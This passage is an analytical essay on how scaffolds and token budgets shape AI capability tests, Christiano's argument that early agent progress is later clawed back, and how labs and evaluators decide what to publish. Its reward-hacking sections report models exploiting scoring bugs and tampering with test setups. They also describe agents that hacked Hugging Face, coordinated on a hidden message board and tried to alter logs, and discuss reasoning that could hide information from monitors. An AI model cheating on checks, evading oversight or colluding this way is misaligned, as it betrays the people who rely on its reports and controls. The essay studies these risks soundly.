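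More tokens don't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models in one simple scaffold, with token budgets well above the usual ones, and let them submit any number of answers. In half of the runs, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Points gained beyond the usual budget | Points gained by submitting again |
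|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

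The two gains overlap, because each new submission also uses tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On the coding benchmarks, testers already allow enough tokens, and allowing more produced almost no gain.

Resubmission is a very simple scaffold feature, yet it raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by more than the differences Liu and Han usually found between good coding tools. The figures count a run as a success if any of its answers was right, which overstates the performance of a model that can't tell which answer to keep. This hardly matters on SWE-Bench Pro, since models that reached a correct answer generally kept it. It also doesn't matter much to a hacker, who finds out immediately whether an attack has worked.

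These results depend on the scaffold as well as on inference. AISI's models needed a feature that summarised older history, or they would have filled their context windows long before 50 million tokens. AISI says it can't separate the contributions of scaffold and model exactly. But the scaffolds were simple, and AISI got these results without a commercial coding tool.

### A score of 42% and a threshold of 50%

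Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model scores 42% in the company's test. If the company is confident that no other scaffold would add more than 5 points, the score could be at most 47%, and the company can release the model without the safeguards. If another scaffold might add 14 points, the score could be 56%, and the test hasn't shown that the model is below the threshold.

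Both allowances are realistic. Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than 5 points between most pairs of scaffolds on familiar bug reports. McFadyen and colleagues raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by 14 points just by letting models try again.

The company also has to allow for chance, because its tasks are only a sample of the dangerous things someone might ask for. With 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100), or 4.9 points. To be 95% sure that it isn't underestimating the model, the company should add 1.645 times that, or 8 points, which already brings the score to the threshold. If it also allows 5 points for the scaffold, only 3 are left for chance, and it would need about 730 tasks to get the margin that small. METR used 170 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. So in a test of ordinary size, a score of 42% is too close to the threshold to be sure the model is below it, however good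 the scaffold is.

Suppose somebody releases a new tool and the company tests the model with it. A score well above 50% would show that the model has crossed the threshold. A score of 43% would be mildly reassuring, although the model might still score higher with another scaffold.

Whether the new tool improves safety depends on what the company would have done without it. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, a company that allowed a 14-point margin for the scaffold would already have added the safeguards, so the new tool could only give it a reason to remove them. A company that added no margin to the 42% would have released the model without the safeguards, and a high score with the new tool could stop that release. The tool therefore improves safety most at a company that fails to leave a margin but would act on a high score.

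A company can also run the model in several scaffolds and take the best result, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend, but the best score is partly luck. If five equally good scaffolds have scores with a standard deviation of 3 points from run to run, the highest of the five will be about 3.5 points too high on average. METR once calculated a time horizon of about 10 hours for an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as whichever real agent did best on it. METR considered this much too high to describe any real system. For a safety test, though, overestimating a model's capability is better than underestimating it.

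The choice of scaffold may not matter if a model's estimated capability is far below the dangerous level. METR estimated that, in a bad case, OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes six months after its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophes it was assessing, and a scaffold would have had to lengthen the time horizon by about half to reach that. The company with the 42% score could likewise create a margin by lowering its threshold to 36% instead of waiting for a better tool. It would sometimes add safeguards it didn't need, but it wouldn't speed up AI progress.

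### The evaluators' dilemma

*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on LessWrong, argues that companies move on to the next model before anyone has understood the current one, so every model has abilities that nobody has found. In the post's view, by the time a test shows that a model has crossed a red line, its real abilities may be far past it. Studying the problem is risky too, because techniques that get more out of old models will probably work on new ones.

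One commenter on the post argued that this creates a dilemma for METR and for AI Village, a project in which AI agents use computers to pursue open-ended goals. Such projects either miss what models can do and give people false confidence, or find it by doing competitive elicitation work in public, which helps everyone who wants more capable AI. The commenter thought both groups should campaign for a pause instead.

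Another participant doubted that scaffolds matter enough for either half of the dilemma to hold. Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line and 74% with a better set-up. METR had worked hard on its scaffolds, which beat many commercial ones on METR's own tasks, but it would have gained more by waiting six months for companies to improve their *post-training*, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The first participant answered that Cursor and Claude Code exist for a reason, and that building coding agents isn't METR's job.

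METR's later comparison supports the second participant's view, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If weak scaffolds had been hiding much capability, these models should have done better with Claude Code and Codex than with METR's own scaffolds, but they did not.

But the same reply undermines the case for building coding tools to measure models. If most hidden capability comes out only through training, a toolmaker can't reveal it, and neither can an outside tester without access to the model's parameters. Such testers then have to rely on what the developer tells them, as METR did with OpenAI. The second participant thought that post-training could hide a lot, and took the arrival of reasoning models as evidence that it had done so before.

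A third participant thought that the overhang had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out most of what a model can do on the kinds of task used in training. This participant also thought that heavy spending on inference might show what ordinary models would do 6 to 12 months later, but that the cost would make this somewhat impractical. AISI's results suggest that the estimate of 6 to 12 months was about right, but that the view of cost was too pessimistic. An increase from 2 hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months at the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI had estimated with small budgets. An attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI around $10 on average and never more than $60.

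The tester also has options that the dilemma leaves out. A tester can buy more tokens, which gives competitors no information they couldn't work out for themselves. A tester can also build a better scaffold and publish only the score, or tell only the developer. A commenter on the post suggested something similar for prompts that get dangerous information out of a model, which was to show policymakers that the prompt works but keep its wording secret. A developer can still learn from private work how to improve its model, so keeping the work private reduces the second half of the dilemma but doesn't remove it.

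Another good experiment proposed in the discussion would test whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best possible elicitation. Running an old model in a new scaffold would show how much capability earlier tools had failed to elicit. If its scores hardly rose, a new coding tool would probably reveal little in today's models either.

### Whether measurement needs a product

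Most of the evidence so far comes from testers using their own simple scaffolds. AISI found its late successes with a basic loop and a large budget. METR did as well with ReAct as with Claude Code. Neither group had to find customers, and their results didn't depend on a tool that earns revenue for model developers.

Testers can't build a polished scaffold for every field, and companies put much more work into their commercial tools. One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that the scaffolds behind AI Village and a test in which Claude runs a vending business had received less than a tenth of the hours that went into Claude Code. Anthropic blamed many of Claude's mistakes as a shopkeeper on missing tools and careless prompts. A company that sells software for running shops would have strong reasons to fix these problems, and its product might show that models are better at business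 than they appear in the tests.

Products also show how models perform outside tests, which has usually lowered METR's opinion of them. Agents that could solve hard programming tasks made disastrous errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party. METR therefore treats its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what models can do in practice. The worry about hidden capability is that tests understate what models can do, and both can be true of the same model in different fields.

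Testers can already compare several good coding products and their own scaffolds, so one more tool adds little. Cale's tool would also have been a poor test of most thresholds. Two of the four in Anthropic's current policy concern chemical and biological weapons, and advice on writing good tests wouldn't show whether a model can help build such weapons.

A scaffold specialised for biology or hacking could reveal much more of a model's hidden capability than a general one, because general tools handle some of that work badly and the results bear directly on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It would also be the most dangerous kind to sell or publish. The model's developer and its trusted testers have the best reason to build one, and they can use it without releasing it.

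## Whether progress on agents now means slower progress later

In the case against coding tools, any speed-up of AI progress is a loss. Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023) that a speed-up from better agents might do no net harm, because progress would later slow down and so make up some of the lost time when it mattered more. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as ARC Evals. His post mainly defends publishing what evaluators learn about AI systems, but he also responds to the worry that such knowledge helps people build better agents.

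Companies were then investing billions of dollars in larger models. Christiano reasoned that if they invested only millions in agents, developers would leave a growing number of easy improvements unmade. Once agents became profitable, companies would invest much more in them and developers would make these improvements all at once, so AI would become much more capable within a short time. Any improvement that developers make now can't add to that later increase.

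He thought the argument would be stronger if the overhang were very large. If existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, the most important thing would be to notice this and slow down work on models beyond GPT-4.

### What a day gained today is worth

Suppose AI would reach a worrying level of capability on day 100 and a dangerous one on day 300. A new tool brings the first date forward to day 90. Because developers have already made some of the easy improvements, getting from the worrying level to the dangerous one now takes 205 days instead of 200. The dangerous level therefore arrives on day 295, rather than on day 290 as it would have without this slowdown. The early period is 10 days shorter and the later one is 5 days longer, so the clawback is one half.

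Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more useful the later days are. Let c be the clawback and v the value of a later day, measured in present days. The net value of bringing progress forward by one day is then

c·v − 1

Christiano guessed that c was 0.5 and v was about 2, which gives zero. He was sympathetic to estimates of c from 0 to 0.9.

| Clawback (c) | Net value if v = 1 | Net value if v = 2 | Net value if v = 4 |
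|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If c is 0, the day is lost, however valuable later days are. If c is 0.9 and v is 2, the trade yields a net gain of 0.8 of a present day. It breaks even when c equals 1/v.

Christiano expected later days to be more valuable for two reasons. Safety researchers could study failures in systems much closer to the dangerous ones, which he guessed made a day at least twice as useful to them. Governments also respond to what AI can already do. He thought one extra day for policy work in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. Useful policy research had already increased in quantity and quality, so he didn't find it plausible to object that this research comes from altruists, who wouldn't work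 much harder as the danger grew.

The result is sensitive to extreme values of v. If v is equally likely to be 1 or 5, its average is 3, and with a clawback of 0.5 the trade is worth half a day. But one commenter pointed out that Christiano seemed to assume the next big jump in capability wouldn't kill everyone. If there is a 10% chance that the later days never come, a v of 2 falls to 1.8, and Christiano's neutral trade becomes slightly harmful.

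Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, partly for reasons the formula leaves out. But he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents to improve safety. He thought the effort would achieve very little because other developers were already looking for the same improvements. The formula's net value has to be multiplied by the number of days a builder's work brings progress forward, and that number is tiny for most builders.

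### Why the clawback could be small or negative

Christiano noted that the clawback must average zero over all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day makes everything after it happen one day sooner. It should be above zero in fields with little investment, which can expand easily later, and below zero in fields that already have a lot of it. He put software above zero, and the quantity and quality of computer chips well below zero.

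He illustrated the idea with an imaginary history in which people trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thought that world would have been safer because the next step would have been too expensive for companies to take quickly and easier for governments to regulate.

Another commenter objected that people who work on agents now reduce today's overhang but also learn how to build agents, so they will get more out of the stronger models that arrive later. Christiano had heard a similar objection about momentum. He admitted that the issue wasn't completely straightforward, but he thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI supported his view.

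### The claim that agents are a safer kind of AI

Christiano's other reason for being relaxed about agents was that he considered them an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He compared training a larger model end to end with reaching the same capability by putting a weaker model in a scaffold that divides the work into steps humans understand.

One of Christiano's examples was AutoGPT, an early agent that used GPT-4 to break a goal into steps and carry them out. At each step, the model does what it predicts a person would approve of, so he thought even 2023 models would avoid plans that people found unacceptable. Such an agent doesn't need a measurable goal to maximise, which should reduce *reward hacking*, where an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success instead of doing the task. He thought agents might become as useful as humans before any serious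 reward hacking appeared.

He also thought that a weaker model would be less likely to deceive its developers by behaving well in training while pursuing other goals. And if people can see the separate steps, they can check what the system is doing and intervene.

A commenter doubted that any of this was a reason to promote agents, since developers would rely on them anyway. Christiano replied that, at a given level of capability, a shift towards better agents and smaller models would still make the world safer. But toolmakers can't hold capability fixed, because a new scaffold works with the strongest model on sale as well as with weaker ones. Improving Cursor doesn't give Anthropic a reason to train a smaller model, and would give it a reason to train a larger one if better tools made strong models more profitable.

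### The reply that training would replace scaffolding

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed with Christiano about sharing information but expected agents to develop differently. He wrote that AutoGPT didn't work, and that he knew of hardly any task on which dividing up the work beat a good prompt. Another participant mentioned Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, whose developers had shown that the parts of its scaffold mattered. Habryka accepted the example, but suspected that outsiders were building elaborate scaffolds because they couldn't train the models. He expected OpenAI to solve the same problem mostly with reinforcement learning and add a little scaffolding at the end.

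Habryka therefore expected end-to-end training in complicated environments to be the fastest path to capable agents. He thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop, because the resulting systems would be hard to inspect and to align with what people want. He suggested that Christiano support only agents that divide their work into understandable parts and are not trained end to end.

Christiano answered that he was writing about the engineering of scaffolds, which would have little effect on anyone's ability to train agents end to end, and he edited the post to make this clearer. He predicted that the gap between a model's immediate answers and what it could do with written reasoning and tools would keep growing, and that models trained on outcomes would still use steps that at least looked comprehensible to humans. He gave a 50% chance that handing parts of a task to helpers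 that see only their own part would improve performance about as much as written reasoning does. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance.

### How developers train agents now

Habryka was right about the training. When it launched its Codex agent in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the underlying model as a version of o3 trained by reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks to, among other things, rerun tests until they passed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes the training of GPT-5-Codex in almost the same words. OpenAI trained both models not only to pass tests but also to follow instructions and match human preferences about code.

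Other developers have done the same on a large scale. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on about 120,000 coding tasks. On those from real bug reports, the model could edit files and run commands, and it earned rewards when its code passed automatic tests. The training also made it better at maths and general reasoning, which weakens the defence that coding agents are too specialised to matter for AI in general. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) calls end-to-end training of agents "a central goal" and reinforcement learning the primary tool for it.

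This training can make a large difference. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning alone raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%, using only about 6,000 training examples. That gain is larger than most users would get by switching between good scaffolds. Larger models, which start from higher scores, may gain less.

Two papers from 2026 also provide evidence against Christiano's claim that scaffold engineering would have little effect on end-to-end training. *Polar* (2026) presents a method for training a model inside an existing scaffold by using the messages that pass between them, without changing the scaffold's code. *LEGO-RL* (2026) applies a similar method to three coding agents. Developers can therefore turn many published scaffolds into training environments, even if the scaffolds weren't designed for training.

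Developers have a reason to collect different scaffolds. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a model trained in only one scaffold learns its conventions, such as the order in which it presents earlier messages, and does worse when they change. The developers therefore trained the model in several. They included mini-SWE-agent because its simplicity gives a clean training signal, and scaffolds that shorten or rearrange the message history so that the model would learn to cope with missing information.

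This matters for Christiano's safety argument because a scaffold made of understandable steps can help produce the kind of model he hoped it would replace. Cale's instructions about writing tests are plain text that anyone can read, but after a model has learned them in training, nobody can find them by reading its parameters.

Scaffolds still matter, though. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that changes a scaffold's tools while the model in it is training. Removing the new tools from the trained model lowered its success rate by up to 7.7 percentage points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model had learned to rely on the tools during training, so the tools may improve performance by less than that.

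Christiano's other predictions about performance have been more accurate. Agents that use tools over many steps can now do jobs that no model could do in a single answer, and AISI found still more ability when it raised token budgets. The evidence on helpers is mixed, since only those with a narrow assignment raised scores in Hu and colleagues' tests.

### Reward hacking and the Hugging Face incident

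Serious reward hacking has appeared while agents still fall short of humans at many kinds of work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models from several developers exploited bugs in its scoring code or tampered with the task setup to get impossibly high scores. The models seemed to recognize that users didn't want this, since they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

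This is a problem for Christiano's view that agents would avoid what humans find unacceptable because they can predict what humans would say. A model can make that prediction correctly and still do something else if its training has rewarded it for high scores. Asking it to behave may not help much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reward hacking rates of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt also asked for only methods the task's designer probably intended. The request clearly didn't prevent cheating, though these figures don't show that such requests make it worse in general.

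Experiments with reasoning models suggest that reinforcement learning is one cause of cheating. It substantially increased how often models exploited flaws in a task's rules, and countermeasures applied after training reduced the problem but did not remove it. Developers of training software now treat cheating as an engineering problem. *LEGO-RL* describes defences against it at several stages, and *Agent Lightning v1.0* includes safeguards with its training data.

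In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to investigate. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), reported in a post with the same title as METR's that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used the board. Within four hours, agents found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

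The incident looks like what Habryka feared from agents trained on outcomes, but its cause is still uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigations that could establish whether such behaviour comes from particular reinforcement learning runs. The incident is stronger evidence against Christiano's forecast than against his underlying argument, because he expected agents to work through steps that a human would approve, and companies mostly trained them to succeed instead.

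Christiano also proposed a form of training that would be less risky. In *process-based* reinforcement learning, an overseer judges a proposed action, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens when the agent carries it out, so the agent gains nothing from tampering with a test it hasn't yet run. But one commenter warned that if the overseer is itself a language model, an agent could learn to exploit its mistakes. Something like this has since happened in a harmless form. According to MIRI, a model that OpenAI used to score answers gave higher marks to those that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models in training learned to mention them, OpenAI used their answers to train further models, and several models became fixated on such creatures.

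### Whether people can still read an agent's reasoning

Many agents' steps still look understandable, as Christiano predicted. METR could follow Claude Opus 4.5's plans in transcripts from Claude Code. OpenAI's agents also left readable messages on their board, but this helped little while the hack was under way.

A model's written reasoning may not show what the model is actually doing. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that nobody can trust written reasoning once training rewards only the final result, because the model then learns to write whatever leads to a correct answer, whether or not it describes how the model got there. Requiring the reasoning to look logical may not help, because the model could hide useful information in logical-looking text. The essay's author had called language models a potentially safe path to human-level AI 20 months earlier, but reconsidered because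 companies had begun using open-ended reinforcement learning.

Participants in the discussion of Christiano's post later argued about the same question. Habryka had predicted that models would do more of their reasoning internally. Another participant replied that current models are bad at this and can't reliably combine even two facts without writing down the intermediate step. Habryka answered that models can solve many difficult problems without writing anything first, and that strange text was already appearing in a DeepSeek model's reasoning.

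The two may have had different tasks in mind, since Habryka granted that models still need written reasoning for the hardest problems. A dangerous plan would probably depend on solving such problems, so monitoring the written reasoning may still be useful. The other participant thought that rewording a model's reasoning would remove most hidden messages. Neither had evidence from the agents of 2026, so Christiano's view on this point has not been confirmed or refuted.

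### What has happened to the clawback

The evidence on c is indirect because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced if developers had neglected scaffolds after 2023. The best evidence for a large clawback is that new general-purpose scaffolds now add little, as would be expected if developers had already made the easy improvements. Liu and Han found such a small gain when they compared a year-old release of Claude Code with the current one.

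But these improvements may have been too easy to remain unmade for long. A scaffold as small as mini-SWE-agent can fix bugs, and someone would soon have written one. Christiano himself pointed out that several people independently discovered the benefits of written reasoning within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people had developed tools like LangChain and AutoGPT several times. Early work on these ideas did little to speed up progress, so any later slowdown would also be small.

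If the first wave of coding tools had brought forward much of the progress that would otherwise have come soon after, progress on agents should have slowed after that wave. One commenter tested METR's time horizons for changes in trend and found one at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, when the doubling time fell from about eight months to about five. The commenter found no significant change after that in data up to about the end of 2025. This is only weak evidence against a large slowdown, because the commenter had an AI model write the test and because companies were also spending more on training, which could have hidden a slowdown in the gains from scaffolds.

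That spending also matters for c. Christiano argued in 2023 that if AI companies bought all the available chips, they would get an immediate boost, but the next boost would have to wait until manufacturers made more chips, and the one after that until they built new factories. Investment in chips would then have a clawback too. But he also thought that improving the supply of chips had a clawback well below zero. Anthropic's spending commitments, which grew along with its revenue from coding tools, will pay for a lot of capacity that doesn't exist yet.

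If three quarters of a tool's acceleration comes from better scaffolds, with a clawback of 0.5, and one quarter comes from extra chip production, with a clawback of −0.5, the average clawback is 0.25. With v at 2, each day of acceleration is then a net loss of half a present day. These shares are illustrative, but Christiano's central estimates give exactly zero, so any contribution from chips makes the result negative.

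A dispute about ChatGPT gives some idea of how much the investment matters. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defends early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In the discussion, one participant estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI progress as $10 billion of extra investment. Another replied that this was only 2% to 5% of total investment, which might bring forward human-level AI by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. The first participant thought the money would have perhaps three to five times the usual effect per dollar, because much of it would go directly to building human-level AI. There was also a small chance that ChatGPT had started a much more intense race between Google and Microsoft.

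Defenders of the research also made an overhang argument about investors. ChatGPT caused such excitement because most people hadn't realised how good language models already were. They would have found out eventually, and if it had happened later, they would have been reacting to a stronger model. It is therefore plausible that slower growth in investment later would partly offset the early increase. But ChatGPT reached about 100 million monthly users within two months, so even if it brought progress forward by several weeks, one more coding tool would do far less.

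Some of the clawback may still be to come, because developers have only recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates this shift to 2024 and explains that the older method, predicting the next token, gives a model a token's worth of information for every token it reads. An agent that learns only whether it passed or failed gets much less. If it passes with probability p, the result of a session carries

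−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit if p is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits if p is 0.01, however many thousands of tokens the session contained. A task that needs ten times as many tokens therefore costs about ten times as much for each bit. Progress could slow once agents have learned what short tasks can teach them. The results of *Agent Lightning v1.0* suggest that small models, at least, hadn't reached that point by August 2026.

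Christiano's estimates of the clawback and v were for 2023, and both have probably fallen since. Scaffolding is no longer neglected, so by his rule its clawback should be lower. And v is the value of a later day relative to a present one. If a day in 2026 is worth twice as much as a day in 2023 was, and later days are worth only what he expected, v falls from 2 to 1, and speeding up AI by a day could break even only if later progress slowed by a full day. For v to stay at 2, the value of time must keep rising as steeply as before. Christiano had already applied similar reasoning to AI as a whole. He thought faster progress before 2022 would have reduced risk, but expected further acceleration in 2023 to do harm, partly because society had begun to put much more effort into understanding AI. With a clawback of 0.25 and a v of 1.5, a new coding tool would cause a net loss of more than half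 a present day for each day it speeds up AI.

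## What companies, evaluators and developers have decided

Christiano strongly discouraged people from trying to make AI safer by speeding up agents, but his post was mainly a defence of evaluators who publish what they learn about agents. Building a tool and telling other people about it are separate decisions. Companies, evaluators and individual developers have made these decisions very differently, and their actions don't always match the reasons they gave.

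### From private use to published code

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that AI laboratories can decide separately what to share, with whom and when. Someone who has built a scaffold can do the same.

| What the builder does | What safety gains | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the tool privately | Only what the builder learns | Very little, apart from fees to the model's maker |
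| Tells laboratories and evaluators what the tool brought out | They can correct a test that underestimated the model | A laboratory can use the finding to improve its next model |
| Publishes scores | Governments and the public learn what models can do | Competitors learn what is possible |
| Publishes the test tasks | Anyone can check the scores and test other models | Developers get a target, and perhaps training material |
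| Publishes the agent's code | Testers can use the agent and see how it got its results | Everyone gets the added capability |

A builder can publish withheld work later, but nobody can take back what is already public. Wasil and colleagues think this asymmetry should count when the consequences are hard to predict. They also suggest that laboratories store findings in private, time-stamped repositories. A time stamp would let a builder prove who had an idea first, which removes one motive for publishing it straight away. Criminals can also use published code, and the builder can't cut off their access.

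According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The essay describes the agreement's binding force as unclear. An independent developer who wanted to share such information privately would have to approach a company or an evaluator directly.

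The same essay shows that it's hard to infer a company's motives from its silence, because a company that keeps a scaffold secret to slow AI progress behaves just like one protecting its lead. Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and former researchers said it had become wary of publishing papers that might help competitors.

### What information about capabilities is worth

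Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefit of sharing information about what AI systems can do was 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from accelerating AI development. This information included test tasks, scores and descriptions of how agents succeed and fail. It also included small improvements in agent design, if an evaluator couldn't easily explain the results without them.

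He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent. A developer that underestimates its model will spend too little on precautions, such as protecting the model from theft. Even a careful developer can make mistakes, such as assuming its model can't tell a test from the real world. He also expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, unless a serious accident came first.

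He thought the harm was small for three reasons. Many people were already advancing AI as fast as they could and running short of chips and trained researchers, so a few more enthusiasts would add little. People who worked with language models already had a good sense of what the models could do, so published results mostly informed outsiders. And recent progress had come from larger models and more efficient training, neither of which required detailed knowledge of where models failed.

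This last reason has become weaker. Developers now train models on whole coding tasks, so a published set of tasks with automatic scoring can be directly useful to them. The benefit has probably shrunk too, because far more people know what agents can do than did in 2023, and Christiano expected dangerous capabilities to become more obvious with time. But AISI's tests with large token budgets show that evaluators still get surprising results. Even at the low end of his estimate, a quarter of the benefit would still outweigh the harm.

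However, Christiano's estimate doesn't justify selling a coding tool, because he was comparing the good and bad effects of information. A coding tool mainly does work for its users, and any information it reveals about models is a by-product.

Publishing results can also change how much risk competitors take. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled a technology race in which competitors can improve their chances of winning by cutting corners on safety. If capabilities are private, a competitor may wrongly believe it is behind and take more risks. If capabilities are public, two competitors who see that they are close may both cut corners to get slightly ahead.

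Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much greater capability raises the chance of winning. When luck matters a great deal, competitors gain so little from taking risks that the race is safe whatever they know. As the race becomes more decisive, private information is at first more dangerous than public information. This reverses only when the race is highly decisive.

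Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. If their result holds for AI, it supports Christiano unless the race is highly decisive, and Anthropic seems to think it might be. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI systems to develop their own successors. But the Emery-Xu model covers only what competitors know about each other, and Christiano expected much of the benefit to come from governments.

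### Publishing the test but not the agent

ARC Evals released its first public report on agents in 2023. The report explained how to test whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems, as an early warning of dangerous models. ARC Evals left out the details of its agents and the transcripts of what they had done, though Christiano believed that it should eventually share considerably more.

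An outsider soon built a similar agent anyway. In *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, Thomas Broadley describes writing an agent that could attempt the same kinds of task, from searching Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. He used one prompt for every task and spent perhaps two or three hours improving it. He did not run the last three of the twelve tasks because he thought his agent was very unlikely to succeed at any of them. His work shows that the secrecy did little to stop imitation, but it does not show whether ARC Evals' agents were better at the hardest tasks.

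Broadley was then torn about whether to publish his own code. He thought better scaffolds sped up dangerous capabilities as much as they sped up AI safety work. But his prompts used only techniques already on the internet, and any programmer could easily have reproduced them.

One commenter advised against publishing the code of any state-of-the-art agent and recommended publishing the evaluation instead. The commenter thought this would provide most of the benefits, because laboratories could test their own models, others could build new benchmarks, and researchers could use the tasks to develop agents that refuse to do dangerous things.

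Others think this advice has the risks backwards. In another discussion, a researcher testing whether language models can do science wanted to measure the ability without improving it. The researcher was happy to use standard methods, such as giving the model a few worked examples, but felt that repeatedly refining a scaffold would go too far. A commenter replied that publishing a benchmark, or a good result on one, advances capabilities much more than publishing a simple scaffold that does well on that benchmark.

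The commenter's first example was Sakana AI, a company that had built a scaffold for automating research. The commenter argued that its code mattered less than the news that language models could more or less carry out a scientific project from start to finish. The other examples were ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and FrontierMath. In the commenter's view, everyone had learned from results on these benchmarks that OpenAI's work on reasoning models was promising, and no scaffold from the benchmarks' makers could have had as much influence. The commenter wasn't sure that hard benchmarks do harm overall, since AI companies may have equally good tests of their own. The researcher conceded that the commenter might be right about benchmarks, but was sceptical of arguments that would rule out testing altogether, because nobody can choose safety measures without knowing what a model can do.

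Later evidence partly supports the commenter. If companies trained their models on tasks like those in popular benchmarks, as Hu and colleagues suspected, the benchmarks may have improved coding agents more than any single scaffold did. But developers can now also use published scaffolds to train models, so releasing the code isn't harmless either.

The risk of a benchmark also depends on its subject. A participant in a third discussion considered tests of automated AI research much riskier than tests of bioterrorism or cybercrime, because they weren't worried that AI researchers would try to raise their models' scores on the latter. The makers of Locus, for example, advertise it with a score on AI research. Keeping the tasks private and publishing only the scores would reduce the problem, though outsiders would then have to trust the tester.

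*Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark* presents a test of machine-learning skill. A critic called the benchmark a capabilities project that would help cause what it forecast. The developer replied that people outside the main laboratories need a clear picture of what the leading models can do, but admitted to having made the benchmark seem "cool and impressive" in a way that might not serve that aim.

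These developers measured models but hesitated over what to build or release. None of them was selling a product. One commenter in Cale's thread went further and avoided scaffold work entirely. A person who holds back in this way gives up an interesting project but changes the field very little, since many others were already building these tools.

### What METR and AISI publish now

METR, formerly ARC Evals, has become more open. For a later study of AI research engineering, it released the test environments, data from human experts, its analysis code and the agents' transcripts. METR said it did this to help future research. The human data make the agents' scores much easier to interpret. With eight hours each, people did slightly better than the best agent, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. This is close to what Christiano had asked for. The release also means that METR has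 published tasks on automated AI research, the subject that most worried the participant in the third discussion.

The UK's AISI publishes the code of Inspect, its evaluation framework, so testers elsewhere can run the same tests in the same way. According to a former employee, its teams normally maintain their own collections of tests and run them from time to time, including on unreleased models, but publish only some results, without much of a pattern.

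Someone checking whether AISI still tested new models for the ability to copy themselves could find results only up to the third quarter of 2025. Those results seemed to cover only models without outside scaffolds such as Claude Code. Companies that give AISI early access may learn of a problem in time, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone has checked.

### Anthropic's change of course

According to Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the company published four guides to building agents, which Barbaste and colleagues describe as a coherent design philosophy. The first explains when to let a model direct its own work and when to use a fixed sequence of steps. Two others cover writing good tools and managing the text a model receives.

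The remaining guide describes Anthropic's own research system, in which one agent assigns work to several others. In an internal test, this design scored 90.2% higher than a single agent, though it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

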